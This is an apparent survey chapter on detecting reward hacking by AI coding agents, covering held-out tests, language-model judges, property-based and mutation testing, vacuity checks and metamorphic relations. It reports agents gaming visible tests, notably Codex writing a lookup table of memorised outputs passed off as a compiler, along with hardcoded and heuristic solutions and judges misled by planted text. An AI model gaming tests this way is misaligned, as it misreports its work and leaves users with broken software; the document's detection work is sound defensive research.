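Gabor and colleagues tested the use of held-out cases to detect cheating. They took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition tasks, and removed a random 30 percent of each problem's test cases, up to ten. An agent then had ten minutes to work in a folder containing the problem, a template, the remaining cases and a script that ran them. Nobody told the agents that other cases existed. The agents were Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro, all models that have since been replaced by newer ones. They also ran two other detectors, a check for edits to the test files and a set of language-model judges that read the problem and the final program. A person reviewed whatever any detector flagged.

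Fourteen submissions passed every visible case and failed at least one held-out case. Seven were hacks and three were heuristics. The other four were honest attempts that each failed exactly one held-out case, three because they were too slow and one because it missed an edge case.

Five of the seven hacks came from the nine problems with faulty tests, some of which were nearly impossible to pass honestly. On the 145 sound problems, the held-out cases flagged two hacks, three heuristics and the four honest attempts. They missed three of the six Claude Code heuristics that had passed all the visible cases. Gabor and colleagues attribute this to a poor spread of test cases in the original suites.

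The judges did better. On the sound problems, GPT-5 missed nothing the reviewers knew of and raised one false alarm, over a legitimate program with an adjustable parameter. GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no errors on these problems. Gabor and colleagues concluded that the held-out cases added little, since they found almost nothing the judges had missed, and dropped them from later experiments.

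That conclusion rests on very few cases. The comparison of judges covers 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, with 12 confirmed hacks. Only four of the hardcoded solutions were on sound problems, and a judge that missed half of all such hacks would still catch all four one time in sixteen. The reviewers also only spot-checked submissions that no detector had flagged, so a cheat that got past every detector would probably have gone uncounted. Short competition programs are also easy to read, and Gabor and colleagues note that others have had less success with judges on larger codebases. The detectors in the TRACE benchmark did much worse.

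What counts as a false alarm also depends on the purpose of the check. Gabor and colleagues were looking for cheating, so flagging a slow but honest program counted as a false alarm. Someone who wants working software would want to catch that program, because it passed the visible tests but does not do the task. A judge looking for cheating would pass it. Because the two methods catch different problems, a developer with the resources for both has reason to run both. On sound problems, no hardcoded solution passed all the held-out cases, so Gabor and colleagues suggest using them as a first filter to reduce calls to the judge. They add that held-out tests cost less to run and, unlike a model, can't be misled by text planted in the code.

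A random split catches little besides hardcoding, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a program fails $k$ cases in the full suite, and its author ignored which cases were visible. It passes the visible part only if all $k$ failures land in the held-out part. With 30 percent of the cases held out, the chance of this is about $0.3^k$, which is 30 percent for one failure, 9 percent for two and under 3 percent for three. Programs with several failures mostly fail a visible case too, and programs with no failures pass both parts. The held-out cases therefore catch mainly programs that fit the particular visible cases and programs that fail only once or twice. The four honest attempts, with one failure each, fit this pattern.

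### A split by composition: SpecBench

In SpecBench, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, visible tests check one feature at a time and held-out tests combine features. Each of the 30 tasks asks an agent to build a whole program from a written specification. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a parser to 110,000 for an operating-system kernel. Tasks have an average of 59 visible tests and 93 held-out tests. For a database, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while one held-out query does all three. The specification requires these combinations, and the reference solution passes both suites.

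Each run's score is the gap between the two pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}.$$

Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent running several other models, produced about 2,000 runs. Almost all the agents came close to full marks on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. Weaker models had similar visible scores but larger gaps between visible and held-out scores. The gap also grew with the length of the reference solution. Its 90th percentile, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length predicts the gap only roughly, with an $R^2$ of 0.21.

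The most extreme example that Zhao and colleagues describe is a "compiler" made of a table of memorised test programs. Codex ran the visible tests through a real compiler, then wrote 2,900 lines of code that stored the outputs and looked up the matching one for each program. This scored 97 percent on the visible tests and 0 percent on the held-out ones. Earlier in the same search, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that scored 53 percent on the visible tests and 43 percent on the held-out ones. The search kept the table because it ranked candidates only by their scores on the visible tests.

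The database with a separate handler for each query feature is a more typical failure. It passed 100 percent of the visible tests but 35 percent of the held-out ones. A query that joined employees to departments and then grouped the results by department failed because the grouping code could not find columns added by the join.

When the visible tests are too simple, the agent can be given harder ones. Zhao and colleagues first added visible tests that combined features, then added combinations about as hard as the held-out ones, keeping the held-out suite fixed. On the database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, though this result rests on only 11 held-out tests, each accounting for about 9 points. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, apparently because the extra tests imposed conflicting requirements on closely connected code. On several other tasks it hardly changed. Visible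 tests that combine features seem to help when the agent could have built a correct solution but had no reason to, and to help much less when the combinations are hard in themselves.

### Why the two studies disagree

EvilGenie draws its visible and held-out cases from the same set, so a heuristic that works on that set passes both, just as B passes any number of cases made from two overlapping intervals. SpecBench's held-out tests exercise interactions that no visible test covers, so the visible score poorly predicts the held-out score, and a failure shows up regardless of how the program passed the visible tests.

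The studies also differ in their tasks and measures. A competition answer is a short program with one job and few features to combine, while a database has many. Gabor and colleagues counted confirmed cheats, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured a difference in pass rates, which honest faults also increase. The contrast between 14 flagged submissions and gaps of 50 points or more therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the split.

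An earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, which they reprint with SpecBench, offers a slightly closer comparison. Agents tried to improve existing programs against a public score, and the team counted how often that score rose without any rise in a private one. This happened in 46.8 percent of runs on scheduling and packing problems, where the private score used a larger collection of test instances, and in 73.8 percent of runs on routines for graphics processors, where the private score measured the speed of a complete training job that used the routine. These are different kinds of problem, so the comparison is only suggestive, but here too the private test that put the code to a new use exposed failures more often than the one that supplied more instances.

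Splitting tests by composition takes little effort, even on a small task. Suppose the visible interval tests cover an unsorted list, a pair of touching intervals and a list with a gap, each in a separate case. A held-out case can combine all three features, such as [5,8],[1,2],[2,3], whose right answer is [1,3],[5,8]. Solution A returns an empty list, B returns [1,8], and C returns the right intervals in the wrong order. Because this case was designed around possible errors rather than picked from a pool of tests, it catches all three solutions.

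### Does the gap measure gaming?

Zhao and colleagues call $\Delta$ the reward hacking gap and treat any positive value as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests. They argue that a genuine implementation would pass both suites because the held-out tests check only what the specification requires. A gap shows that the program is faulty but not how the fault arose, and several other researchers have objected to the inference. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how reward hacking emerges in training, says that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones "is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking". *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) contrasts SpecBench's gap, a difference between test outcomes, with direct observation of hardcoding or tampering. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* compares the rewards from a weak and a strong verifier during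 training and has the same difficulty, because the weak verifier also passes honest attempts that contain bugs.

A program that doesn't game the tests can still score lower on held-out tests if those tests combine features. Suppose each feature works in a share $q$ of situations, independently of the others, and each held-out test needs $m$ features at once. The program then passes a share $q$ of the single-feature tests and $q^m$ of the combined ones. With $q = 0.9$ and $m = 3$, it scores 90 percent and 73 percent, a gap of 17 points. With $q = 0.97$ and the same $m$, the gap is 6 points. This effect can explain small and moderate gaps, but not a compiler's drop from 97 percent to zero.

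The study's own evidence mostly supports the objection. Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate exploits when they inspected the programs, and they say the agent was not deliberately hacking in the case of the database. The coverage experiment also supports the objection. If agents were neglecting combinations only because no visible test rewarded them, adding tests for those combinations should have closed the gap generally, but it clearly did so on only one task.

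Zhao and colleagues also tested a compiler that had not been developed against SpecBench. Claude Opus 4.6 had written its 186,000 lines under continuous human supervision, using a standard collection of over 900 test programs. The compiler scored 97.8 percent on the visible tests and 83.3 percent on the held-out ones. They present this 14.5-point gap as evidence that reward hacking extends to supervised work. A simpler reading is that the failures came from a gap in the tests used during development. Those tests contained only valid programs, and nearly all the failures were on invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one with a `break` outside any loop.

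This result can't serve as a baseline for honest work and be subtracted from the median gap of 55 points among autonomous agents on the same task. The supervised compiler was a far larger project, and about half of the 299 held-out tests came from the collection its developers had used. A fairer baseline would come from the same agents, given the same specification and time but no visible tests. If their held-out scores stayed the same, the gap would reflect what the agents can't yet build. If the scores improved, that would mean the visible tests had drawn effort away from the real task, as they did when the search replaced a working compiler with a table.

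Estimating how often agents cheat requires reading the code that failed the held-out tests. *Countdown-Code* does this with a language model that is given both the visible and held-out tests and flags a program only if it copies values from the visible cases or returns fixed answers that fit them. Whether the agent cheated matters much less when deciding whether to accept a solution, because a database that can't group joined tables is unfit for use either way.

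The held-out pass rate is also a better basis for that decision than the gap. On the C compiler task, the agents whose gap was zero had written compilers that did not work at all.

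## Testing properties that must hold for every input

A *property* is a statement that must be true of the output for every valid input, such as that no two output intervals overlap. A program can check this even on lists that nobody has solved, whereas a held-out case is useful only if somebody can work out its right answer.

A *property-based test* runs a program on many generated inputs and checks whether each result satisfies a property. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) presented a tool that does this for Haskell programs. The programmer writes properties as Haskell functions, and the tool tests them on random inputs. According to *Etna* (Keles, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of later tools, the QuickCheck paper is the most cited in the history of its conference, by a factor of two. The usual library for Python is Hypothesis.

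### Generators and shrinking

Besides the property, the developer supplies a generator, a short program that draws the inputs. For the interval task it could pick a length for the list, draw two numbers for each interval and put the smaller one first. That last step matters because [5,2] is not an interval, and a genuine solution that crashed on it would count as a false reject. Writing $\mathrm{pre}(x)$ for "the input $x$ is valid", $f$ for the program and $P$ for the property, the test samples from the claim

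$$\text{for every } x:\quad \mathrm{pre}(x) \Rightarrow P(x, f(x)).$$

When an input fails, most libraries shrink it by trying simpler versions and keeping any that still fails. Glock, Bauer and Pinzger (2025), in *Teralizer*, give an example in which a failing input of 776,837 shrinks to 1. Solution B, which always returns a single interval, might first fail on a dozen intervals with three-digit endpoints. Shrinking could reduce these to [0,0],[1,1], for which B returns [0,1]. A person can then quickly tell whether the program or the property is wrong.

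How strongly a pass suggests that a solution is correct depends on the generator. Hypothesis draws 100 inputs by default. If each input were a random list of two intervals, the test would almost certainly expose B. With fifty intervals in each list, B would pass all 100 about 13 percent of the time, because it rarely fails on lists that long. A good generator therefore draws short lists as well as long ones. QuickCheck already let programmers inspect the distribution of their test data, as Claessen and Hughes explain on the tool's web page.

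Some inputs are hard to generate because they must meet strict conditions. Keles and colleagues use the example of a binary search tree, in which every key to the left of a node is smaller than the node's key and every key to the right is larger. Inserting a key into a valid tree should leave it valid. The simplest generator builds trees at random and discards the invalid ones, for which the property is vacuously true because it covers only valid trees. This works for search trees, less well for red-black trees, which have further rules, and not at all for C programs free of undefined behaviour. If the generator rarely produces a valid input, the test can pass after checking the property on very few inputs.

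Discarding inputs can also hide faults. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the database PostgreSQL that skips any query the server rejects, so the test cannot detect a server that rejects a valid query. A solution that reported an error on every difficult input would pass a side-check built this way. The check should determine whether an input is valid from the input alone, and count an error on a valid input as a failure.

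### Four properties of merged intervals

A developer might write down four properties for the interval task:

1. The output runs from left to right, and no two of its intervals overlap or touch.
2. The output covers every input interval.
3. Every endpoint in the output is an endpoint in the input.
4. The output covers no point that the input leaves uncovered.

On the list [5,8],[1,2],[2,3], the right answer is [1,3],[5,8]. The table shows what the three degenerate solutions return and which properties expose them.

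| Property | A returns an empty list | B returns [1,8] | C returns [5,8],[1,3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In order, none touching | passes | passes | **fails** |
| 2. Every input interval covered | **fails** | passes | passes |
| 3. Endpoints come from the input | passes | passes | passes |
| 4. Nothing extra covered | passes | **fails** | passes |

A passes three of the four because an empty list has nothing out of order, has no endpoints and covers no points. C always covers the right points, since joining two overlapping intervals neither adds nor loses any, but it can leave intervals overlapping or in the wrong order. B passes properties 1 to 3 on every input because its single interval has no neighbour to touch, contains all the others and takes both its ends from the input.

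A developer could easily stop after three properties, but these don't check whether the output preserves the gaps between intervals. Property 3 rules out an answer such as [0,9], but if the right answer has $k$ intervals, an output can fill any of the $k-1$ gaps between them and still satisfy properties 1 to 3. That leaves $2^{k-1}$ acceptable outputs, or 512 for ten intervals, and only one is right. B fills every gap, but a function that joins any two intervals less than 2 apart would also pass, as would one that fills gaps only on long lists. Generating more inputs cannot help, because these functions satisfy the first three properties on every input.

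*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes an air traffic control simulator in which an aircraft that had to circle a fixed point flew a stable, correctly shaped racetrack 8.5 nautical miles away from it. A set of property tests written for this manoeuvre kept passing because they checked only the order of the legs, not the aircraft's position.

With property 4 added, the interval check fully tests correctness without any stored answers. Properties 2 and 4 ensure that the output covers exactly the same points as the input, and property 1 allows only one way to write those points as a list. Property 3 is then redundant because it follows from the other three.

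If the check tested property 4 only at whole numbers, B's answer of [1,4] to [1,2],[3,4] would pass, because both cover 1, 2, 3 and 4. An exact check collects all the endpoints of the input and the output, then tests each endpoint and the midpoint between each neighbouring pair. No other point needs testing, because coverage cannot change between two neighbouring endpoints. In this example, B fails at the midpoint 2.5, which its output covers and the input does not.

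Sorting shows how easily a property can be too weak or too strong. A check for order alone would pass GenProg's empty list. The opening example in the Hypothesis documentation also requires the input and output to contain the same set of values, but a set ignores repetition, so a sort that turned [2,2,1] into [1,2] would pass. The example can also reject a correct sort, because its generator draws floating-point numbers, which by default include "not a number". That value is not less than or equal to anything, so any sort fails the order check on a list that contains it and another number.

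### Invariants written by hand and inferred from runs

An *invariant* is a condition that must stay true throughout a program's run or across all its outputs. The four interval properties are invariants of the output, and a person can write them down from the meaning of the task. Software can also generate candidate invariants. Naziri and colleagues describe the best-known tool for this, Daikon, as inferring likely invariants from execution traces, the records of the values a program's variables held as it ran. Daikon starts from a stock of possible conditions, such as one number never exceeding another, and keeps those that no recorded run violates.

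An inferred invariant describes the recorded runs, which may be a poor sample. From the three visible interval tests, such a tool could conclude that the output always contains exactly one interval, a rule that accepts B and rejects genuine solutions. A single run of a correct program on [1,2],[5,6] would eliminate this rule, but more runs do not help if the program is wrong. *PROGRESS* (2026), which describes a search tool for regression tests (checks that a new version of a program still behaves properly), explains that assertions derived from a faulty version inherit the fault, while properties derived from the intended behaviour can expose it. It is safer to infer invariants from a trusted program, such as a slow one that tries every possibility, and to have someone confirm each one.

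Many handwritten invariants only forbid things, so code that does too little satisfies them. Part of Canedo's simulator must maintain an aircraft's permission to start its approach through brief interruptions, for at most four seconds. The code dropped the permission too early, which satisfied the natural property that it never holds the permission for longer than four seconds. Canedo therefore requires every set of properties to include at least one that code that does too little would fail, for example that something happens exactly once. In the interval task, property 2 meets this requirement, and without it the empty list would pass.

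### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures the strength of a set of tests by planting faults in a correct program. A tool makes small changes, such as replacing `+` with `-` or `>` with `>=`, and runs the tests on each altered copy, or mutant. The tests kill a mutant if at least one of them fails. Glock and colleagues illustrate this with an absolute-value function, which returns $x$ when $x \ge 0$ and $-x$ otherwise. One mutant changes the condition to $x = 0$. A test that the function returns 0 for 0 still passes, but a property test that it returns every $x \ge 0$ unchanged fails at 1, where the mutant returns −1.

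Keles and colleagues prefer this measure to code coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, because higher coverage does not always mean finding more bugs. But mutation testing relies on the assumptions that real faults are small departures from a correct program and that tests which catch simple faults also catch complicated ones. Solution C fits the first assumption because it is the standard solution with one line missing, but a lookup table does not fit it. A high mutation score is therefore better evidence that the tests catch honest errors than that they catch exploits.

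When the standard solution for the interval function joins two intervals, it keeps the later end. Suppose a mutant always keeps the second interval's end, so that [1,10],[2,3] becomes [1,3]. The mutant passes all three visible tests because none of them includes an interval that contains another. Property 2 catches it quickly because one interval contains the other in a third of randomly drawn pairs.

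It is also possible to damage the output and leave the code alone. Vikram, Lemieux and Padhye (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?*, define a *property mutant* as a function that runs the correct program $f$ and then spoils its result:

$$f'(x) = \mathrm{mut}(f(x)).$$

Three of these are enough to test the interval properties. Reversing the output breaks property 1, deleting an interval breaks property 2, and joining two neighbours breaks only property 4. A developer who had written only the first three properties would see the last mutant survive, and would learn that a property was missing before any solution exploited the gap.

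A mutant can survive because the inputs were poor or because the property doesn't cover the fault. To separate these cases, *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (2023) counts a mutant as killed only when a test makes it violate the stated property, and recognises that some mutants differ from the original in ways that no test of that property can reveal. Catching those mutants requires another property, while better inputs can catch the rest.

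### How much property tests add

The evidence on the strength of property tests looks contradictory. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, Ravi and Coblenz (2025) ran mutation testing on 40 projects that use Hypothesis. The average property test found about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test, which checks chosen examples, and 76 percent of the mutants found turned up within the first 20 inputs. Canedo saw far less benefit from adding 12 suites of property tests to the simulator, which already had 3,819 handwritten tests. Out of 366 mutants in four modules, the property tests killed only 3 that the handwritten tests missed, while the handwritten tests alone killed 64.

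The two studies are easier to compare side by side. Canedo quotes the totals for Ravi and Coblenz, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction.

| | Ravi and Coblenz | Canedo |
|---|---|---|
| Mutants killed by either kind of test | 1,610 | 187 |
| Only by example tests | 1,143 (71%) | 64 (34%) |
| By both | 222 (14%) | 120 (64%) |
| Only by property tests | 245 (15%) | 3 (2%) |
| Kills per property test, relative to an example test | about 50 times | 6 to 33 times |

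In both studies, one property test finds far more faults than one example test, but example tests find more in total because there are so many of them. The per-test ratios need some discounting because one property test runs a hundred or more inputs. They reflect the number of tests somebody has to write more than the computing time. Canedo also counts any test that touches a module, and so treats the ratios as order-of-magnitude estimates.

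Property tests add more to some test suites than to others, probably in part because the suites differ in thoroughness. Glock and colleagues built a tool that turns existing unit tests into property tests. When the original tests were machine-written and killed 48 to 58 percent of mutants, the tool raised that share by 1 to 4 percentage points. When they were mature tests written by developers, which already killed 80 percent, the gain was 0.05 to 0.07 percentage points. A primary verifier with three visible tests is much closer to the weak end of this range, which suggests that a few properties would add more to it than they did to Canedo's suite.

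Canedo found a further cause in the property tests themselves. An aircraft waiting to land flies a racetrack whose width should be twice its turning radius. The test compared the measured width with an expected width, which it computed by calling the simulator's own turning-radius function with the aircraft's actual speed. One mutant lowered that speed from 230 to 200 knots, which multiplies the radius by $(200/230)^2$, or about 0.76, and makes the racetrack 24 percent too narrow. The test allowed an error of only 6 percent, but it still passed because the expected width had shrunk by the same amount.

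Canedo calls this *anchoring* the expected value to the code under test, and checked the explanation by changing the tests. Taking the expected speeds from published procedures instead killed 8 more of that module's 46 mutants. Changing a sound test to take its expected value from the code stopped it killing 4 of 19 mutants. The results are more convincing because Canedo recorded the predictions before measuring, but they come from one system and one author. Anchoring accounts for only 9 of the 32 mutants that survived the original property tests in the racetrack module, while 15 were in functions that the tests never called.

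This mistake is easy to make in a side-check on submitted code. Suppose the check for property 1 calls the submission's own function for deciding whether two intervals overlap. If that function wrongly treats [1,4] and [4,5] as separate, the submission leaves them separate and the check still passes. To catch the error, the check has to compare the intervals with its own code.

Some evidence also suggests that example tests and property tests catch different bugs when the same model writes both. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 write both kinds of test for 16 short exercises whose official solutions contain bugs. Each kind found 11 of the 16 bugs, and together they found 13. The sample is small, and Tanaka and colleagues first removed incorrect tests, which a developer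 could not do as easily.

### Properties written by language models

If a model can write the properties, they take very little of an expert's time, but early results were modest. In the 2024 version of their study, Vikram and colleagues gave three models the documentation of 40 functions from Python libraries. With the best setup, in which GPT-4 first listed properties and then wrote tests for them, 42 percent of the tests ran without errors and held on the real library. Many of these tests checked very little. For example, a test that a list of running totals is as long as its input would also accept a list of zeros. Vikram and colleagues drew up 200 properties from the documentation and counted one as covered if a working test rejected at least one mutant (an altered version of the function) that violated it. Over five attempts per function, the best setup covered 20.5 percent of the properties.

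Models have improved a great deal since, and the errors have changed. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuardBench*, tested four coding agents on 291 requirements from real Python projects. For each requirement, an agent saw the written specification, the code repository and a reference implementation. It then wrote checks, together with inputs on which to run them. Zhong and colleagues ran the result on three kinds of program:

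- the correct implementation
- a version that violates the requirement but passes the project's own tests
- valid alternatives that differ only where the requirement leaves a choice

The violating version is a degenerate solution by construction, so this is an unusually direct test of model-written side-checks. The agents caught it on 65 to 82 percent of the tasks, but they also rejected a valid program on 15 to 27 percent. They got everything right on 45 to 63 percent, at a cost of $0.43 to $1.79 per task. The models included GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, both since superseded, so current models may do better.

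Better inputs would have fixed only some of the failures. When Zhong and colleagues swapped in inputs known to expose the violation, about two thirds of GPT-5.6-sol's misses disappeared. For Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about three quarters of the misses remained, because the checks accepted the wrong behaviour even when the inputs triggered it.

On 100 of the tasks, Zhong and colleagues showed the agents the violating version instead of the correct one and told them to follow the specification, not the code. The share of tasks on which the agents got everything right still fell by 19 to 31 percentage points, and their checks now rejected the correct implementation on 12 to 41 percent of tasks. A model that sees a degenerate solution while writing properties may therefore write ones that the solution satisfies. It seems wise to have the model write them from the task statement alone,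 before it sees any candidate, although Zhong and colleagues did not test how well agents do without an implementation.

Running each property on a trusted solution first removes some false rejects. *PROGRESS* did this with 880 generated properties and discarded the 64 that failed. But a property can fit the trusted solution too closely and still reject other good ones. On the same 100 tasks with a correct reference, GPT-5.6-sol's checks rejected a valid program on 21 tasks, but rejected the reference itself on only 4 of them. Screening against the reference alone would have missed the false rejects on the other 17. Screening against two or three genuine solutions written in different ways would work better.

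The study by Naziri and colleagues shows that failures may need a lot of sorting. They ran an agent with Claude Opus 5 on ten large programs, including databases and compilers. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had built the agent for Python packages in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, where 28 of 50 sampled bug reports were genuine. In Naziri and colleagues' run, documentation stated the property behind 78 percent of the tests. About 41 percent of the tests compared the output with that of another implementation or another run, for instance through metamorphic relations, which link the outputs of related inputs. Generating the tests cost about $2.20 per feature.

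Of 30 distinct failures sampled from these tests, only 9 were real faults. A simpler tool, which never runs its own tests, found 4 real faults in 30, but with samples this small the difference could be chance. In a longer hunt for bugs, the researchers used a model to discard false alarms, then read and reproduced each remaining candidate before reporting it. Of the 180 reports they filed, developers had confirmed 109, including 65 new bugs, and rejected 3. All but 24 of the reported bugs were wrong results, which a test that checks only for crashes would miss. In one, the database ArangoDB returned a null value instead of an empty string when replacing text in an empty string.

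The rate of 9 in 30 does not carry over directly to side-checks. Mature programs are right nearly all the time, so most alarms about them are false even when the test is careful. If perhaps half of the candidate solutions are wrong, a larger share of the alarms would be real. But a bad property does more systematic harm in side-checks, because one based on a misreading of the task can reject every genuine solution.

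### Checking that a specification is not satisfied trivially

If a formal statement is too weak, Lean may also accept a proof that doesn't solve the task. A *vacuity check* tests whether a specification holds for trivial reasons.

Suppose somebody wants to prove that an interval function is correct and writes this statement: for every non-empty list of intervals $[s,e]$ with $s \le e$, if every interval has $e < s$, then the output has properties 1 to 4. The inequality in the second condition is reversed by mistake. No list meets both conditions, so the statement is true of every function, including solution A, and Lean would accept the proof.

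Two quick checks can reveal this mistake. The first is to replace the conclusion with "false" and try to prove the statement again. If the proof still succeeds, no input satisfies the conditions. The second is to look for one concrete input that satisfies them. The list [1,2],[5,6] should, but testing it shows that it doesn't.

A statement can also have sensible conditions but a conclusion that is too weak. If it required only properties 1 and 3, a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Trying to prove the same theorem about functions known to be wrong can reveal this weakness. For the interval task, these functions could return an empty list, the unchanged input or B's single interval. If a proof succeeds for any of them, the specification needs strengthening.

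Researchers test model-written specifications in similar ways. Zhong and colleagues describe one approach that runs a specification as code, checks whether it accepts a reference program, and counts how many incorrect programs it rejects. Another approach proves that the specification is equivalent to an expert's version. The proof is more conclusive, but it requires an expert to write that version, which is the kind of work a side-check is meant to avoid.

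Vacuity checks would not have caught the fault in Canedo's racetrack test, which compares two numbers that both come from the program under test. The numbers can differ, so replacing part of the test with "false" makes it fail, as a meaningful test should. To find this kind of fault, somebody has to read the test and trace where each expected value comes from.

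## Comparing answers on inputs that are related

For some tasks, it is hard to check a single output on its own. When a program looks for the shortest route between two places, a tester can easily check that the roads in its answer exist and connect, but checking that no shorter route exists means solving the problem again. The tester can instead run the program on the return journey and compare the two lengths. If every road is equally long in both directions, the shortest routes must have the same length, so a program that reports 30 one way and 28 the other has made at least one mistake.

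A *metamorphic relation* is a rule that says how a program's output must change, or stay the same, when its input changes in a known way. Metamorphic testing runs a program on an input and on an altered copy of it, then checks whether the two outputs follow the rule. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) named the method in *Metamorphic Testing*. Segura, Sánchez and colleagues, who later surveyed the field, trace the idea to earlier work on numerical programs and fault tolerance. Xin's audit applied the same method to verifiers.

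Let $f$ be the program, $t$ the change to the input and $g$ the change that should follow in the output. The relation then requires, for every valid input $x$,

$$f(t(x)) = g(f(x)).$$

In the route example, $t$ swaps the start and the destination, and $g$ leaves the length unchanged. Other relations are inequalities, such as the fact that closing a road cannot make the shortest route shorter.

Checking a relation takes at least two runs, while a property can be checked on a single output. A violated relation is also less informative, because it shows that at least one of the outputs is wrong but not which.

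### New tests from tests already passed

Chen and colleagues start from the tests that a program has passed, which testers usually put aside because those tests revealed no faults. They assume that the program is still faulty, ask which fault a passed test could have missed, and build a new input to expose it.

One of their examples is a binary search, which looks for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly discarding half of the list. A faulty version skips one element too many whenever it moves to the right half. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly finds 25 in sixth place. The tester can use that position to identify the neighbours of 25 and search for them too. The program should find 18 in fifth place and 40 in seventh, but it reports that both are missing.

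A tester can also use one output to choose the next inputs. If the program returns a shortest route between two towns that passes through a third, the tester can ask it for the shortest route from the start to the third town and from there to the destination. The two lengths must add up to the length of the original route. This check works even with one-way roads, where the return route may have a different length.

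Chen and colleagues require that building a new case and checking its result take less time than running the program, so the added time comes mainly from the extra run.

### Three relations for merged intervals

For the interval task, the checks can start from the visible test [1,3],[2,6], whose known answer is [1,6]. Adding 10 to every number in the input should add 10 to every number in the answer. Reordering the intervals should not change the answer. Adding a distant interval, such as [20,21], anywhere in the input should add that interval to the end of the answer and leave the rest unchanged.

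| Altered input | Right answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted: [11,13],[12,16] | [11,16] | **empty list** | [11,16] | [11,16] |
| Reordered: [2,6],[1,3] | [1,6] | **empty list** | [1,6] | [1,6] |
| Distant interval last: [1,3],[2,6],[20,21] | [1,6],[20,21] | **empty list** | **[1,21]** | [1,6],[20,21] |
| Distant interval between: [1,3],[20,21],[2,6] | [1,6],[20,21] | **empty list** | **[1,21]** | **[1,3],[20,21],[2,6]** |

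Shifting the input immediately exposes the lookup table. Solution B returns a single interval from the smallest endpoint to the largest, so it fails on any input with a gap. It still passes both the shifting and reordering checks, because those endpoints move with the input and don't depend on its order.

Solution C, which merges without sorting, misses a merge only when the distant interval comes between the two that overlap. Given [1,3], [20,21], [2,6], it compares [2,6] only with [20,21], so it doesn't find the overlap with [1,3]. If [20,21] comes first, C merges the other two correctly but lists the result after [20,21]. A strict comparison rejects that answer because of its order, while one that ignores order accepts it.

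C shows why relations need to be combined. Reordering the visible test doesn't expose it, because the test has only two intervals and they overlap. Adding a distant interval at the end doesn't expose it either, whatever the starting list. Adding the interval and then reordering the list produces the input in the last row. A developer with a few relations can apply them in pairs automatically, without writing anything new.

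The choice of starting input matters as much. Suppose the developer shifts a randomly generated list instead of one from a visible test. The lookup table contains neither the list nor its shifted copy, so it returns an empty list for both. The relation holds because adding 10 to every number in an empty list leaves it empty. The lookup table would pass thousands of such tests, but it fails the first one that starts from a visible case, where its answer to the original list isn't empty. Starting from a visible case also makes the right answer to the altered input known, so each relation can turn one visible test into many held-out cases without anyone having to solve them.

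Visible tests can't be the only starting points, because they may lack the features that trigger a fault. For example, merging an already merged list should change nothing. This check can't catch C on the visible tests, because C's outputs there are single intervals, which stay the same when merged again. But given [1,3],[6,8],[2,7], C returns [1,3],[2,8], and running C on that output gives [1,8].

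### How many relations approach an answer key

Liu, Kuo and colleagues measured how close a set of relations comes to a full answer key in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (2014). They used five Java programs of 153 to 929 lines, including one that packs items into several knapsacks and one that multiplies sparse matrices. Students with no practical testing experience received three hours of training, then had 90 minutes per program to list as many relations as they could. On average, each student found between two and six valid relations per program.

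The relations found three real faults in the original programs before the experiment proper had begun. Liu and colleagues repaired these, generated 4,733 mutants, and compared three ways of testing them with about 1,000 inputs:

- random inputs with no answer key, which reveal a fault only if the program crashes
- random inputs with the repaired program as an answer key
- inputs linked by relations, with no answer key

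If these detect $n_{\text{crash}}$, $n_{\text{key}}$ and $n_{\text{rel}}$ mutants, the share of the gap that the relations close is

$$M = \frac{n_{\text{rel}} - n_{\text{crash}}}{n_{\text{key}} - n_{\text{crash}}}.$$

With all the students' relations, $M$ ranged from 0.96 to 1.18 across the five programs. It could exceed 1 because the altered inputs sometimes triggered faults that the random ones missed. But three to six randomly chosen relations, depending on the program, were enough on average to close 90 percent of the gap.

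Of the 99 relations that the students found, 19 each closed at least 90 percent of the gap by itself, while 14 each closed less than 10 percent. Liu and colleagues noticed that the weakest sets contained similar relations, so they asked four experienced assessors to group the relations by similarity. In 14 of the 20 combinations of assessor and program, drawing each relation from a different group detected significantly more faults, and did so more consistently, than drawing relations at random.

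The interval task has the same pattern. B satisfies all four relations (shifting, reordering, doubling every number and repeating an interval) for much the same reason, so a developer who wrote all four would learn no more about B than from writing one.

Three to six relations are probably too few to catch degenerate solutions. The mutants did not have to pass an earlier set of tests, whereas solutions that reach a side-check have already passed the primary verifier, which removes the easy cases. The students' lists also contained 11 invalid relations, one in ten of the total, which a trainer removed before the experiment. Most took less than a minute to spot, but a developer who missed one would reject correct programs.

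### Relations that theory guarantees

An invalid relation is easiest to write when it rests on a general expectation about how programs behave. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative, with the relation that replacing a word with a synonym should not change the label. Synonyms often differ slightly in tone, so a changed label may be correct, and the survey notes that a violation may need further analysis.

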